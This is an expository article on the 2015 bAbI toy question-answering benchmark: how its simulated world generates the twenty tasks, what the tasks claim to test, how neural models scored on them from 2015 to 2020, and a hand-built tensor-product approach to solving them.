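# The bAbI toy tasks and their influence on synthetic benchmarks for machine reasoning

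## The twenty bAbI tasks and how they were generated

bAbI is a set of twenty small question-answering tasks that test whether a model, meaning a program that learns from examples, can reason about simple text. Facebook AI Research, the social media company's laboratory, released it in 2015. Every question comes with a story, a list of short statements about people, objects and places, and the model has to work out the answer from that story. A computer program wrote all the stories, questions and answers. Researchers call such a test a synthetic benchmark. Its main attraction is control, since whoever runs the generator knows every correct answer in advance and can make the questions harder or easier. The stories would not trouble most schoolchildren. They did trouble the learning systems of 2015. Later systems came close to full marks, and researchers have argued since about how much reasoning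 such a score takes.

### Why the designers wrote their own test

Teachers check whether pupils have understood a text by asking questions about it and comparing the replies with an answer key. The method carries over to machines because the marking is so easy. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, had a larger ambition, a program that could hold a conversation, but nobody had a reliable automatic way to mark a conversation. The reply to "Where is Mark?" is simply right or wrong. They also noted that one can recast more or less any language task as a question, so a single format would let them test many different abilities. ("AI-complete" is an old joke term for problems so hard that solving one would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole.)

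Reading tests for machines already existed in 2015. Aristo, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, drew its questions from school science exams of increasing difficulty. MCTest had 660 stories, each with questions. Weston's group objected that a single question in these collections could require the reader to work out whom a pronoun refers to, draw a deduction and supply some common sense. When a system got the question wrong, its builders could not tell which ability was missing. Right answers were also hard to interpret, because the best systems relied on hand-written patterns or on statistics from very large text collections, and Weston's group doubted that such systems were much more than light upgrades of older information-extraction software.

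The existing test closest to what the bAbI designers wanted was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system reads, for example, that Joan thanked Susan for the help she had received, and must say who received it. Its results are easy to interpret, but answering requires knowledge of the world that the sentence does not contain, and the challenge supplies no training examples. The designers wanted a self-contained test, with training examples that include everything a learner needs to answer the test questions. Providing training examples also let them measure how many a learner needs to master a skill.

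A second motive was to encourage better methods. With enormous amounts of real text, simple models often beat elaborate ones. Models that only count short runs of words, for example, predict the next word well without understanding the text. Researchers who always work with big data may therefore keep refining simple methods and never find better ones. Artificial data had helped researchers find new methods before. The XOR problem, a tiny logical puzzle, helped motivate neural networks, and artificial rings of points helped motivate some well-known clustering methods. The designers hoped for a loop in which tasks expose a weakness, someone invents an algorithm that fixes it, and someone else writes new tasks to break the new algorithm.

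### One skill per task

The design borrows from software testing, where programmers check a large program with many small tests, each covering one part, so that a failure shows which part is broken. Weston and colleagues wanted each task to be a "leaf" test of this kind, as independent of the others as possible and checking one aspect of behaviour in the simplest way they could find. Later tests could then combine skills. The examples below are condensed from the paper's samples. Stories in the released data are often longer, with more irrelevant statements.

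| Skill | Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining facts | 1. Single supporting fact | Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary? | office |
| | 2. Two supporting facts | John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football? | playground |
| | 3. Three supporting facts | John picks up the apple, goes to the office, then to the kitchen. Where was the apple before the kitchen? | office |
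| Argument order | 4. Two-argument relations | The bedroom is north of the bathroom. What is the bedroom north of? | bathroom |
| | 5. Three-argument relations | Fred gave the cake to Bill. Who did Fred give the cake to? | Bill |
| Yes/no | 6. Yes/no questions | John is in the playground. Is John in the classroom? | no |
| Counting and lists | 7. Counting | Daniel picks up and drops a football, then takes milk and an apple. How many objects is Daniel holding? | two |
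| | 8. Lists/sets | Daniel picks up the football. Daniel picks up the milk. What is Daniel holding? | milk, football |
| Negation and uncertainty | 9. Simple negation | Fred is no longer in the office. Is Fred in the office? | no |
| | 10. Indefinite knowledge | John is either in the classroom or the playground. Is John in the classroom? | maybe |
| Pronouns and joint subjects | 11. Basic coreference | Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio. Where is Daniel? | studio |
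| | 12. Conjunction | Mary and Jeff went to the kitchen. Where is Mary? | kitchen |
| | 13. Compound coreference | Daniel and Sandra went to the office. Then they went to the garden. Where is Daniel? | garden |
| Time | 14. Time reasoning | Julie went to the park this afternoon. Yesterday Julie was at school. Where was Julie before the park? | school |
| Deduction and induction | 15. Basic deduction | Gertrude is a sheep. Sheep are afraid of wolves. What is Gertrude afraid of? | wolves |
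| | 16. Basic induction | Lily is a swan and is white. Greg is a swan. What color is Greg? | white |
| Position and size | 17. Positional reasoning | A red square sits on a blue square, and a triangle is to the right of the blue square. Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | yes |
| | 18. Size reasoning | The box is smaller than the football. The football fits in the suitcase. Will the box fit in the suitcase? | yes |
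| Path finding | 19. Path finding | The den is east of the hallway, and the kitchen is north of it. How do you go from den to kitchen? | west, north |
| Motives | 20. Agent's motivations | John is hungry. John goes to the kitchen. Why did John go to the kitchen? | hungry |

The first three tasks differ mainly in how many supporting facts a question has. A supporting fact is a statement in the story that the reader needs to derive the answer, and everything else in the story is a distractor. When a question has two or more supporting facts, the reader has to combine them, and each inference that joins two pieces of information counts as one reasoning step.

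Task 4 tests whether a method uses word order. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words but have different answers, so a method that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. Task 5 extends the test to relations among a giver, a receiver and a gift. In the April 2015 version of the paper, Weston and colleagues observed that a learner can answer "Who gave the cake to Fred?" just by naming the person the question leaves out. This is a shortcut, a regularity in the data that yields correct answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. They considered "Who gave the milk?" potentially the hardest question in their sample because this shortcut does not work on it.

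Several of the later tasks draw on earlier research. Tasks 8 and 9 were inspired by work on translating questions into logical form, and counting and listing resemble simple database queries. Task 17 recreates a small part of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early-1970s program that let users converse with a computer about coloured blocks. Task 18 follows the common-sense examples of the Winograd challenge. Task 19 is related to research on following navigation instructions, and it amounts to a search problem because the reader has to find a route by trying connections between rooms.

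The task names suggest broader skills than the tasks test. The designers acknowledged this for deduction and induction, saying that a fuller analysis was beyond their scope. "Basic deduction" uses only one pattern, in which an animal fears whatever its kind fears. "Basic induction" asks for the colour of a swan after the story has given the colour of another swan. Real swans can differ in colour, but in the simulation the designers can make sure that guessing the same colour is correct.

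The tasks were also meant to be independent, but were only partly so. In April Weston and colleagues listed task 6, the plain yes/no questions, as a prerequisite of tasks 9 and 17, and tasks 3 and 6 as prerequisites of task 18. A model that does badly on task 17, positional reasoning, may not understand left and right, or may be unable to handle yes/no questions. The tasks can therefore diagnose a model's failures in the way the software comparison suggests only if one reads the twenty scores together.

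### The simulated world

The bAbI generator writes its stories by running a small simulated world, which the designers compared to a classic text adventure, a computer game in which the player types commands such as "go north" and "get lamp". They named two earlier simulations as models. The first comes from *Towards Understanding Situated Natural Language* (2010), in which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues trained a system to label each word of a sentence with the person, object, place or concept it refers to. Their system could use knowledge of the world to settle ambiguities, such as who "he" refers to. The second comes from the 2014 work that introduced memory networks, neural networks that store each statement in a separate slot and look up relevant slots one after another before answering. That world had four characters, three objects and five rooms, according to *Survey of reasoning using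 Neural networks* (2017), and its makers adjusted the difficulty by limiting how many statements ago the person or thing in question was last mentioned. Tasks 1 and 2 of bAbI continue the questions from that simulation. The bAbI world is somewhat more complex than either earlier simulation.

The world consists of locations, objects and persons, and each of these entities has a state. A person has a location, may be carrying something, and may be hungry or tired. An object can have a size and a colour, and can be edible. A location has neighbours in given directions. Persons, called actors, are limited to a few actions. They can go to a place, get an object, take it out of another object or put it in or on one, give it to somebody, drop it, look around, and examine things. A further action sets an entity's state directly.

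Constraints keep the generated stories coherent. An actor cannot pick up something that anyone is already holding, go to a place not connected to their current location, or drop something they do not have. Within these limits, actors follow any rules they have (a hungry actor may try to find food) and otherwise take random permitted actions, such as wandering. Each task uses only the actions it needs. Task 1 uses only "go", and Task 2 adds "get" and "drop".

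Each run produces a list of commands, such as `joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football`, which a simple automatic grammar turns into English. The grammar has several synonyms for each verb, so "get" can become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" can become "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". It can also replace names with pronouns, which is how the same program that generates task 1 also generates task 11. The program also generates questions about the current state of the world and looks up the answers there, without reading any text.

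The code that Facebook later published adds some detail about this last stage. The code is a rewrite, and its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, states that it cannot reproduce the exact released dataset, but that the developers checked that their numbers were very similar. In the rewrite, a command is a clause with a truth value, an actor, an action and its arguments, so `(true, john, teleport, kitchen)` means that John moved to the kitchen. A clause can also be false, so the program can represent that John did *not* drop the milk. To produce text, the program picks at random among the templates that fit the next clause or clauses. A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names, objects and places.

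The rewritten code also keeps a record, separate from the state of the world, of what a reader could know from the story so far. If the reader knows that John is in the kitchen, the action "John grabs the milk" shows that the milk is there too. The record follows a few logical rules. For example, John cannot be in two rooms at once, so learning that he is in the garden rules out the kitchen, but he can be absent from both. The code stores each piece of knowledge with the action that supplied it, so it can automatically list the supporting facts for every question.

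Because software generates the tasks, users can adjust their difficulty. They can lengthen the route in task 19, add steps in task 18, or set how often a story uses pronouns and joint subjects. They can also print the story as symbols instead of English. In December 2015, Weston and colleagues suggested doing this to study pure pattern combination, or having people rewrite the tasks as more realistic stories.

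### A task 2 story from command to answer

*Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, a tutorial for programmers by Smerity, reproduces a task 2 story from the released data, shown in the middle column below. The commands are reconstructed in the notation of the original simulation, and the last column tracks what a careful reader can infer about the football.

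| Line | Command | Sentence in the story | The football |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `john go bedroom` | John moved to the bedroom. | no information |
| 2 | `mary get football` | Mary grabbed the football there. | Mary has it |
| 3 | `sandra go bedroom` | Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. | no change |
| 4 | `sandra go hallway` | Sandra went back to the hallway. | no change |
| 5 | `mary go garden` | Mary moved to the garden. | in the garden |
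| 6 | `mary go office` | Mary journeyed to the office. | in the office |
| 7 | `where football?` | Where is the football? | answer: office |

The simulation can answer the question directly from its state, which records that Mary is carrying the football and is in the office. A model has only the sentences, so it must find out from line 2 who holds the football and then from line 6 where that person is now. Combining these facts takes one reasoning step, and the data file lists lines 2 and 6 as the supporting facts.

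The other four statements are distractors. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are about people who never touch the football, so a model can discard them by matching names. Line 5 is harder to discard because it names the right person and gives a place that was the correct answer until the next line. A model that does not track order may well answer "garden". The answer also depends on Mary not dropping the ball after line 2, but no line states this, so it is not among the supporting facts. A model that always looks for the last holder and that holder's last move would answer this question correctly without checking for a drop.

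### Format, size and the pass mark

Hugging Face, which hosts public datasets, documents the file format. Every line has a number and is either a statement or a question, and a question line also gives the answer and the numbers of its supporting lines. Questions appear throughout a story. The sample story for task 1 has fifteen lines, with a question after every second statement, so the first question comes after two statements and the fifth after ten, nine of which are distractors. The basic English version has 200 training stories and 200 test stories for most tasks, 1,000 of each for tasks 4, 16 and 19, and 125 of each for task 17.

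Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing in each task. Each answer is a single word or, in tasks 8 and 19, a list of words. They counted a task as passed when a model reached 95% accuracy on the test questions, and said in a footnote that this threshold and the figure of 1,000 training examples were both arbitrary. A high threshold does make some sense because, by their account, the data contain no noise, so a person who can read the language could score 100%. Hugging Face also lists a version with 10,000 training examples per task, so any comparison of scores has to account for which version each model was trained on.

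The simulated world is tiny, with a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically 4 actors, 6 locations and 3 objects per task. The sentences are short and rarely contain nested clauses. A model trained on a thousand questions from one task has seen every name and room many times.

Models can be trained on these files in two ways. With strong supervision, the model is shown which statements are the supporting facts. With weak supervision, it must learn from the questions and answers which statements matter. The designers treated scores under strong supervision as an upper bound for the same class of model under weak supervision. Their real goal was weak supervision, since nobody marks the relevant sentences in ordinary text. They asked researchers to run one model on all twenty tasks without tuning it for each, and then to try it on real-world tasks.

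The release also contained the tasks in Hindi and in a scrambled form unreadable to humans. The scrambling swaps letters consistently, so that "John is in the playground" becomes "Sbdm ip im vdu yonrckblms". This preserves the relations between the words but makes knowledge of English useless. The designers expected a good learning algorithm to score about the same on all three versions. A system that relied on outside resources, such as an English grammar analyser, would probably do worse on the scrambled one.

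### The prerequisite claim

The paper's full title calls the tasks "a set of prerequisite toy tasks", and the argument for taking them seriously rests on the word "prerequisite". In both the April and December 2015 versions, Weston and colleagues "postulate" that performing well on all the tasks is "a prerequisite for any system aiming at full text understanding and reasoning". If they are right, a system that fails a task lacks something it needs, but they concede in both versions that a system that passes all twenty may still lack a great deal.

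Weston and colleagues changed what they concluded from a failure between the two versions. In April, they wrote that a learner that fails on any of the tasks is "definitely *not* going to solve AI". By December, they wrote that for such a learner "there are likely real-world tasks that it will fail on too", and specified that they meant tasks requiring the same kind of reasoning. They kept the wording of the abstract, which still described the tasks as prerequisites for any system that aims to converse with a human when they published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016.

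The December wording is easier to defend. Whether a model fails depends partly on arbitrary settings. In the designers' own experiments, the model failed the counting and lists tasks with one thousand training examples but passed them with several thousand, so failing with few examples doesn't show that a method can never work. Drawing conclusions from failure also assumes that the answer key has no errors and that each question has only one reasonable reading. In either wording, the claim remains a postulate, because the paper doesn't test whether models that fail a bAbI task also fail at the same kind of reasoning in ordinary text. The closest evidence in the December version is that end-to-end memory networks, whose development the tasks had influenced, later did well on some real-world tasks. This suggests that bAbI is useful for developing new algorithms, but it leaves open whether a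 model that fails the tasks could still reason well in ordinary text.

In the December version, Weston and colleagues also wrote that the tasks were meant to test whether a model can discover the reasoning from examples. They foresaw that people might be tempted to write solutions by hand or apply large existing question-answering systems, and granted that this might succeed, but said it would miss the purpose.

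In both versions of the paper, the designers describe the tasks as "not a substitute for real data" and say that the tasks should complement such data, especially while researchers are developing and analysing algorithms. In the December version they add that a method that does well on all twenty tasks still has to prove useful on real data.

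## How models trained on the tasks performed, 2015 to 2020

The paper that introduced bAbI included the first comparison of models on the tasks, in which a standard neural network got about half the questions wrong. By 2020 the best models got fewer than one in two hundred wrong. All of these systems were small by today's standards and learned mostly or entirely from the bAbI files, so their scores don't show what current language models can do.

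### The first comparison

Weston and colleagues compared four kinds of system, some of which had more help than others. The simplest was a classifier that took the story sentences sharing a word with the question, split them into short word sequences and learned which sequences went with which answers. Another was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Both learned only from questions and answers.

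The classical language-processing pipeline used one outside tool to replace pronouns with the names they stood for and another to label who did what to whom. A statistical ranking model then searched combinations of up to three sentences for the best set of supporting facts. The remaining models were memory networks, in their original 2014 form and in several extended forms. Both the pipeline and the memory networks were trained with the supporting facts marked.

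The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,000 training examples per task. The models in the word order and nonlinear match columns also use a variable number of lookups.

| Task | Word sequences | LSTM | Pipeline | Original memory network | + variable lookups | + word order | + nonlinear match | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
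| 2. Two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | 50 | 61 | 98 | 71 | 69 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | 20 | 70 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 98 |
| 6. Yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 99 | 47 | 52 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| 7. Counting | 52 | 49 | 69 | 68 | 78 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
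| 8. Lists/sets | 40 | 45 | 70 | 77 | 90 | 88 | 94 | 91 |
| 9. Simple negation | 62 | 64 | 100 | 65 | 71 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 10. Indefinite knowledge | 45 | 44 | 99 | 59 | 57 | 54 | 97 | 98 |
| 11. Basic coreference | 29 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12. Conjunction | 9 | 74 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 13. Compound coreference | 26 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
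| 14. Time reasoning | 19 | 27 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 15. Basic deduction | 20 | 21 | 96 | 74 | 73 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| 16. Basic induction | 43 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 17. Positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 61 | 54 | 46 | 49 | 57 | 65 |
| 18. Size reasoning | 52 | 52 | 62 | 57 | 50 | 74 | 54 | 95 |
| 19. Path finding | 0 | 8 | 49 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 36 |
| 20. Agent's motivations | 76 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
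| Mean | 34 | 49 | 79 | 75 | 79 | 83 | 87 | 93 |
| Tasks failed (under 95%) | 20 | 20 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The fully extended memory network still failed counting, lists, positional reasoning and path finding. It scored 44 points higher than the LSTM, partly because the LSTM had to work out for itself which sentences mattered. The pipeline is a fairer comparison because it also had labels marking those sentences. It averaged 14 points less than the memory network, despite using tools trained on large amounts of costly hand-labelled English. But it beat the memory network on path finding, which Weston's group attributed to its more thorough search.

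### How a memory network answers a two-fact question

In the earlier football story, Mary grabs the football (line 2), moves to the garden (line 5) and journeys to the office (line 6), while John and Sandra also change places. The question is "Where is the football?"

The network first stores each sentence in its own memory slot as a bag of words, a list of its words without their order. It then scores how well each slot matches the question and picks the highest. Line 2 should score highest, since no other line mentions the football. In the second lookup, the network scores every slot against the question and line 2 together. Lines 5 and 6 both match well, because Mary's name is now part of the comparison. Extra features record which of two sentences is older, so the network can learn to choose line 6. Finally, it scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two chosen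 lines, and outputs the highest-scoring word, "office".

Every score has the form `s(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φ(y)`, where `Φ` turns a text into a long vector recording which words occur in it, and `U` is a learned matrix that maps this vector to a shorter one. The score is the dot product of the two short vectors, which equals a sum with one learned number for every pair of words, one from `x` and one from `y`. The marked facts in the training data identify the line each lookup should have picked, so training can correct each lookup separately.

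### From failed tasks to changes in the model

Weston and colleagues could predict several failures from this design. Two lookups are too few for questions with three supporting facts. A bag of words loses word order, which task 4 depends on. A model that outputs one word cannot answer questions that require a list.

They had not expected the original network to fail on yes/no questions, where it got 47%, or on indefinite knowledge. In hindsight they saw that the scoring formula was the cause. Suppose the question asks about the playground or the hallway, and the supporting fact puts John in one of the two. Because the score is a sum, the network's preference for "yes" over "no" is a number for the place in the question plus a number for the place in the fact. (The other words add a constant, which changes nothing.) "Yes" must win when the places match:

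`q(playground) + f(playground) > 0` and `q(hallway) + f(hallway) > 0`

and lose when they differ:

`q(playground) + f(hallway) < 0` and `q(hallway) + f(playground) < 0`

The first pair adds up to the same total as the second, so the total would have to be both positive and negative. This is the XOR problem in a different setting, and no amount of training data can fix it.

The modified network looks up facts until it predicts a special stop signal or reaches ten lookups. It uses runs of up to three words instead of single words, which preserves some word order. Its matching formula contains a small two-layer neural network and is no longer a plain sum.

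Each change to the model mostly helped the tasks it was expected to help. Allowing a variable number of lookups raised accuracy from 20% to 100% on three supporting facts and from 27% to 100% on basic induction. Adding word order fixed two-argument relations and basic deduction but barely helped yes/no questions, while the nonlinear match fixed yes/no questions but barely helped the other two. Size reasoning needed both changes to pass, with exactly 95%. These results are the best evidence that testing one skill per task worked as a diagnostic. The yes/no failure is especially informative because it surprised people who had written both the tasks and the model.

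The diagnosis was less reliable for the four remaining failures. Lists and counting only needed more training data (5,000 and 10,000 examples). The model still failed positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000 examples. Weston's group concluded that these two tasks seemed to require a general search procedure built into the model, but within the year a network without one passed path finding.

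### Learning without marked facts

The original memory network depended on the marks because each lookup picks a single slot. If the final answer is wrong, the learning procedure cannot trace the error back through an all-or-nothing choice. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a weighted mixture. Their network turns the question into a vector `u`, and each sentence into one vector `m` for matching and another vector `c` for reading out. A lookup then has three parts:

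`pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ)`, `o = Σ pᵢcᵢ`, `next u = u + o`

The softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. Every step is smooth, so a wrong answer produces a small correction to every weight in every lookup, and the model can learn from questions and answers alone.

"End-To-End Memory Networks" (2015) includes a sample story in which John drops the milk, takes it again and later moves to the hallway. Asked where the milk is, the trained network put 88% of its attention in the first lookup on "John took the milk there", all of it in the second on the same sentence, and all of it in the third on "John moved to the hallway". One chosen example is weak evidence that repeated lookups help, but the average results also improved with more lookups. With joint training on 1,000 examples per task, the mean error across the tasks was 25.8% with one lookup, 15.6% with two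 and 13.3% with three.

Most papers from here on report error, which is 100 minus accuracy. With 1,000 training examples per task, the best end-to-end memory network had a mean error of 12.4% and failed 11 tasks. The LSTM failed all 20, and an older type of memory network that guessed the supporting facts by looking for shared words failed 18. With 10,000 examples, a larger end-to-end network with an extra nonlinear step reached 4.2% and failed three tasks. It cut the error on path finding from 66.5% to 2.3% without a search procedure, but got more than half the basic induction questions wrong, although a smaller version had been nearly perfect on that task.

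*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Irsoy and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dynamic memory network, which reads the story word by word with a recurrent network and then makes several passes over the resulting sentence vectors. When trained with the supporting facts marked, it failed only positional reasoning and path finding. Raising the maximum number of passes from two to five increased its accuracy from 16.7% to 95.2% on three supporting facts and from 49.1% to 96.9% on counting.

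In *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016) trained the original Dynamic Memory Network without labels showing which sentences supported each answer. Even with 10,000 examples per task, it had a mean error of 11.8% and failed seven tasks. They suspected that relevant sentences were too many words apart to influence each other, and that a sentence could not draw on anything later in the story. Encoding each sentence separately and then passing information between sentences in both directions reduced the error on two supporting facts from 36.0% to 0.1%. After further changes that made the memory lookups sensitive to sentence order, their final model, DMN+, failed only basic induction.

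### Memories that the network can rewrite

The differentiable neural computer, which Graves, Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), learns to read from and write to a separate block of memory, which they likened to a computer's random-access memory. It can change what it has stored, whereas memory networks do not change the sentences they store. On bAbI, its best run failed two tasks, basic induction and positional reasoning. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) also describes questions about family trees and a map of the London Underground.

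Two months later, Facebook's researchers responded with a model designed more closely around the world bAbI simulates. The network in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) has twenty memory cells, each of which can come to represent a person or an object. A cell updates when a sentence matches either its label or its current contents. After "Mary picked up the ball", the cells for Mary and the ball should both change. If a later sentence says that Mary went to the garden, the ball's cell should change again because its contents now involve Mary, even though the sentence doesn't mention the ball. The network should therefore have stored the ball's location before it reads the question.

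Henaff's group tested whether the entity network was tracking a twelve-sentence story by finding the word closest to the contents of each memory cell. For the milk's cell, that word was "garden", the correct answer. The cells for the football and all four characters also matched the correct locations, though the question asked only about the milk. This is better evidence that the network was tracking the story than a score would be. The entity network was also the first model to pass all twenty tasks with 10,000 training examples.

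### Passing all twenty tasks with one network

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, passes information between all positions in a text through a fixed stack of layers. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) found in *Universal Transformers* that a plain transformer failed ten to twelve of the bAbI tasks even with 10,000 examples, because it fitted the training questions but did not generalize to new ones. Their universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and an added halting mechanism lets each position stop when it has had enough steps. With 10,000 examples, it passed all twenty tasks, both with a separate network for each task and with one network for all of them.

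The halting mechanism also made it possible to measure how much processing the questions received. Positions took an average of 2.3 steps in the task with one supporting fact, 3.1 with two and 3.8 with three. This fits the idea that more reasoning takes more steps, but the stories with three supporting facts are also much longer, so the number of facts is not the only difference between the tasks.

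*Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2020) introduced STM, a model with one memory for items and another for relations between them. Ordinary attention, as used in transformers and end-to-end memory networks, reduces the relation between two stored items to a single number, while STM keeps the whole grid of products between the components of their vectors. Trained jointly on 10,000 examples per task, STM averaged 0.39% error over ten runs and passed all twenty tasks in nine of them. The other run failed only path finding, with 8.8% error.

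### The same models under other conditions

A model that "solves bAbI" in one paper may fail most of the tasks in another. All the results below use weak supervision.

| Model | Training examples per task | Networks | Runs | Mean error (%) | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 1,000 | one for all tasks | best of 10 | 12.4 | 11 |
| End-to-end memory network, larger | 10,000 | one per task | best of 10 | 4.2 | 3 |
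| DMN+ | 10,000 | one per task | best of 10 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 10,000 | one for all tasks | best of 20 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 10,000 | one for all tasks | mean of 20 | 16.7 | 11.2 |
| Recurrent entity network | 1,000 | one per task | best of 10 | 29.6 | 15 |
| Recurrent entity network | 10,000 | one per task | best of 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recurrent entity network | 10,000 | one for all tasks | mean of 5 | 9.7 | 5 |
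| Universal transformer with halting | 1,000 | one per task | best of 10 | 4.55 | 3 |
| Universal transformer with halting | 1,000 | one for all tasks | best of 10 | 7.78 | 5 |
| Universal transformer with halting | 10,000 | one for all tasks | best of 10 | 0.29 | 0 |
| STM | 10,000 | one for all tasks | mean of 10 | 0.39 | 0.1 |

Henaff and colleagues passed all twenty tasks with the entity network by training a separate network for each task and keeping the best of ten runs. A single network trained on all the tasks failed five on average. They also limited each story to its last 70 sentences, except in the task with three supporting facts, where they allowed 130. The designers of bAbI had asked for one model with no tuning for individual tasks.

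A model's best run can show that its design is able to solve a task, while the mean across runs shows how reliably training finds a solution. The difference matters most for the differentiable neural computer, whose error on path finding was 3.9% in its best run and 64.6% on average. Results on basic induction are also erratic. Several models got about half of the questions wrong, including some closely related to models that passed. Xiong and colleagues suggested that a more complex memory update may keep training from converging on the solution to a simple task. If so, a model may fail a task because its training was unstable, even though it is capable of the skill, which makes the benchmark less useful for diagnosis.

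Published comparisons often mix separate with joint training, or best with average results. In their main table, Henaff and colleagues list the entity network's results from training on one task at a time beside the differentiable neural computer's joint results, a mismatch they acknowledge in the appendix. Le and colleagues list the universal transformer's best error as 0.21%, which Dehghani and colleagues had reported for separate networks, and its mean error as 1.12%. *PonderNet* (2021), which describes a later transformer that also learns when to stop, compares that model's average error of 0.15% over five runs with the universal transformer's 0.29%, from its best joint run.

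*Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) holds more conditions constant in its comparison, which covers joint training on 10,000 examples. It reports that the differentiable neural computer passed 18 tasks and several later models passed 19. It also notes that one model with a reported 20 out of 20 used different training settings for different types of task. The differentiable neural computer's 18 is still the result of its best run, though, and its average run passed about nine.

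### What a near-perfect score can show

By 2020 a single network could learn all twenty kinds of question from questions and answers alone, and STM did so nearly every time. In 2015 no system in the designers' comparison had come close, even with the relevant sentences marked. Kumar and colleagues wrote that an ability shown on bAbI may not carry over to real text, but that a model with the ability should at least show it on bAbI.

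The test questions reuse the names, rooms and sentence patterns of the training questions, so a model can score near-perfectly with either a general method of combining facts or one fitted to those patterns. Only tests with new combinations can distinguish the two. Henaff's group also tried the entity network on ordinary text, using the Children's Book Test, in which a model fills in a missing word from a real children's book. The general version scored 48.4% on names and a simplified version 61.6%. The best model in their comparison, which could use the question while going over the passage several times, scored 73.2%.

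Differences of a fraction of a percent do not rank the models. The twenty test sets hold 20,000 questions, so the universal transformer's 0.29% error is about 58 wrong answers and STM's 0.39% is about 78, while STM's error ranged from 0.15% to 0.73% across runs. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) reports the same saturation among models built to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. With 9,000 training examples, many of them scored perfectly, so the tasks could no longer show which models were better. With 900, the tasks still could. RaSoR and BiDAF, for example, both scored 100% on the task with one supporting fact, but 60% and 42% on the task with two.

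The designers wanted a model to pass every task with at most 1,000 training examples per task and no labels showing which facts supported each answer, a harder target than most of these papers aimed for. Henaff's group called this an open problem in 2016, in the paper that reported the first model to pass all the tasks with 10,000 examples each. Two years later, the universal transformer still failed three tasks with 1,000 examples, even with a separate network trained for each task and the best of ten runs counted.

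## What reasoning the tasks require: solutions built by hand

The models described so far had to learn both how to read the sentences and how to combine them. When such a model answers wrongly, it is hard to tell which part failed. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) credit this point to the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, who discussed the tasks in an April 2015 blog post. They responded by removing the learning. They read the sentences with ordinary language-processing tools, wrote the rules of inference themselves, and examined what kinds of inference the twenty tasks needed.

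Reading the sentences was the easy part of solving the tasks. A standard grammar parser and a simple name recognizer split every sentence into its parts without an error, because the language is so limited. According to *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, a short analysis on the web, the first task uses 19 different words. It has four people, five sentence patterns and six places, which allow only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible statements.

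### Facts as products of vectors

Lee's group stored the facts with a method called the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, had introduced in 1990. It assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each *filler*, meaning a thing, and another to each *role*, meaning the position or function that the thing fills. To bind a filler `f` to a role `r`, one multiplies every number in `f` by every number in `r`. The result, written `f rᵀ`, is a grid of numbers, and a whole set of facts is the sum of such grids:

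`T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …`

Multiplying `T` by a role vector recovers the filler, a step known as unbinding:

`T r₁ = f₁(r₁ᵀr₁) + f₂(r₂ᵀr₁) + … = f₁`

Unbinding works perfectly if the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, because then `r₁ᵀr₁` is 1 and `r₂ᵀr₁` is 0. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) point out in a companion report, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, that the weaker condition that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others is enough, though unbinding then uses adjusted vectors.

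For bAbI, Lee's group turned nearly everything into a statement that one thing belongs to another, and kept each statement in its own memory slot in story order. When Mary walks into the garden, Mary belongs to the garden. When she picks up the football, the football belongs to Mary. If `f`, `m` and `g` are the vectors for the football, Mary and the garden, the two facts are `f mᵀ` and `m gᵀ`, and one multiplication combines them:

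`(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀm) gᵀ = f gᵀ`

Mary's vector has length one, so `mᵀm` is 1 and drops out of the product, leaving the grid for "the football belongs to the garden". If the second fact had been about John, the number in the middle would have been `mᵀj`, which is close to zero, and the product would have been close to zero too.

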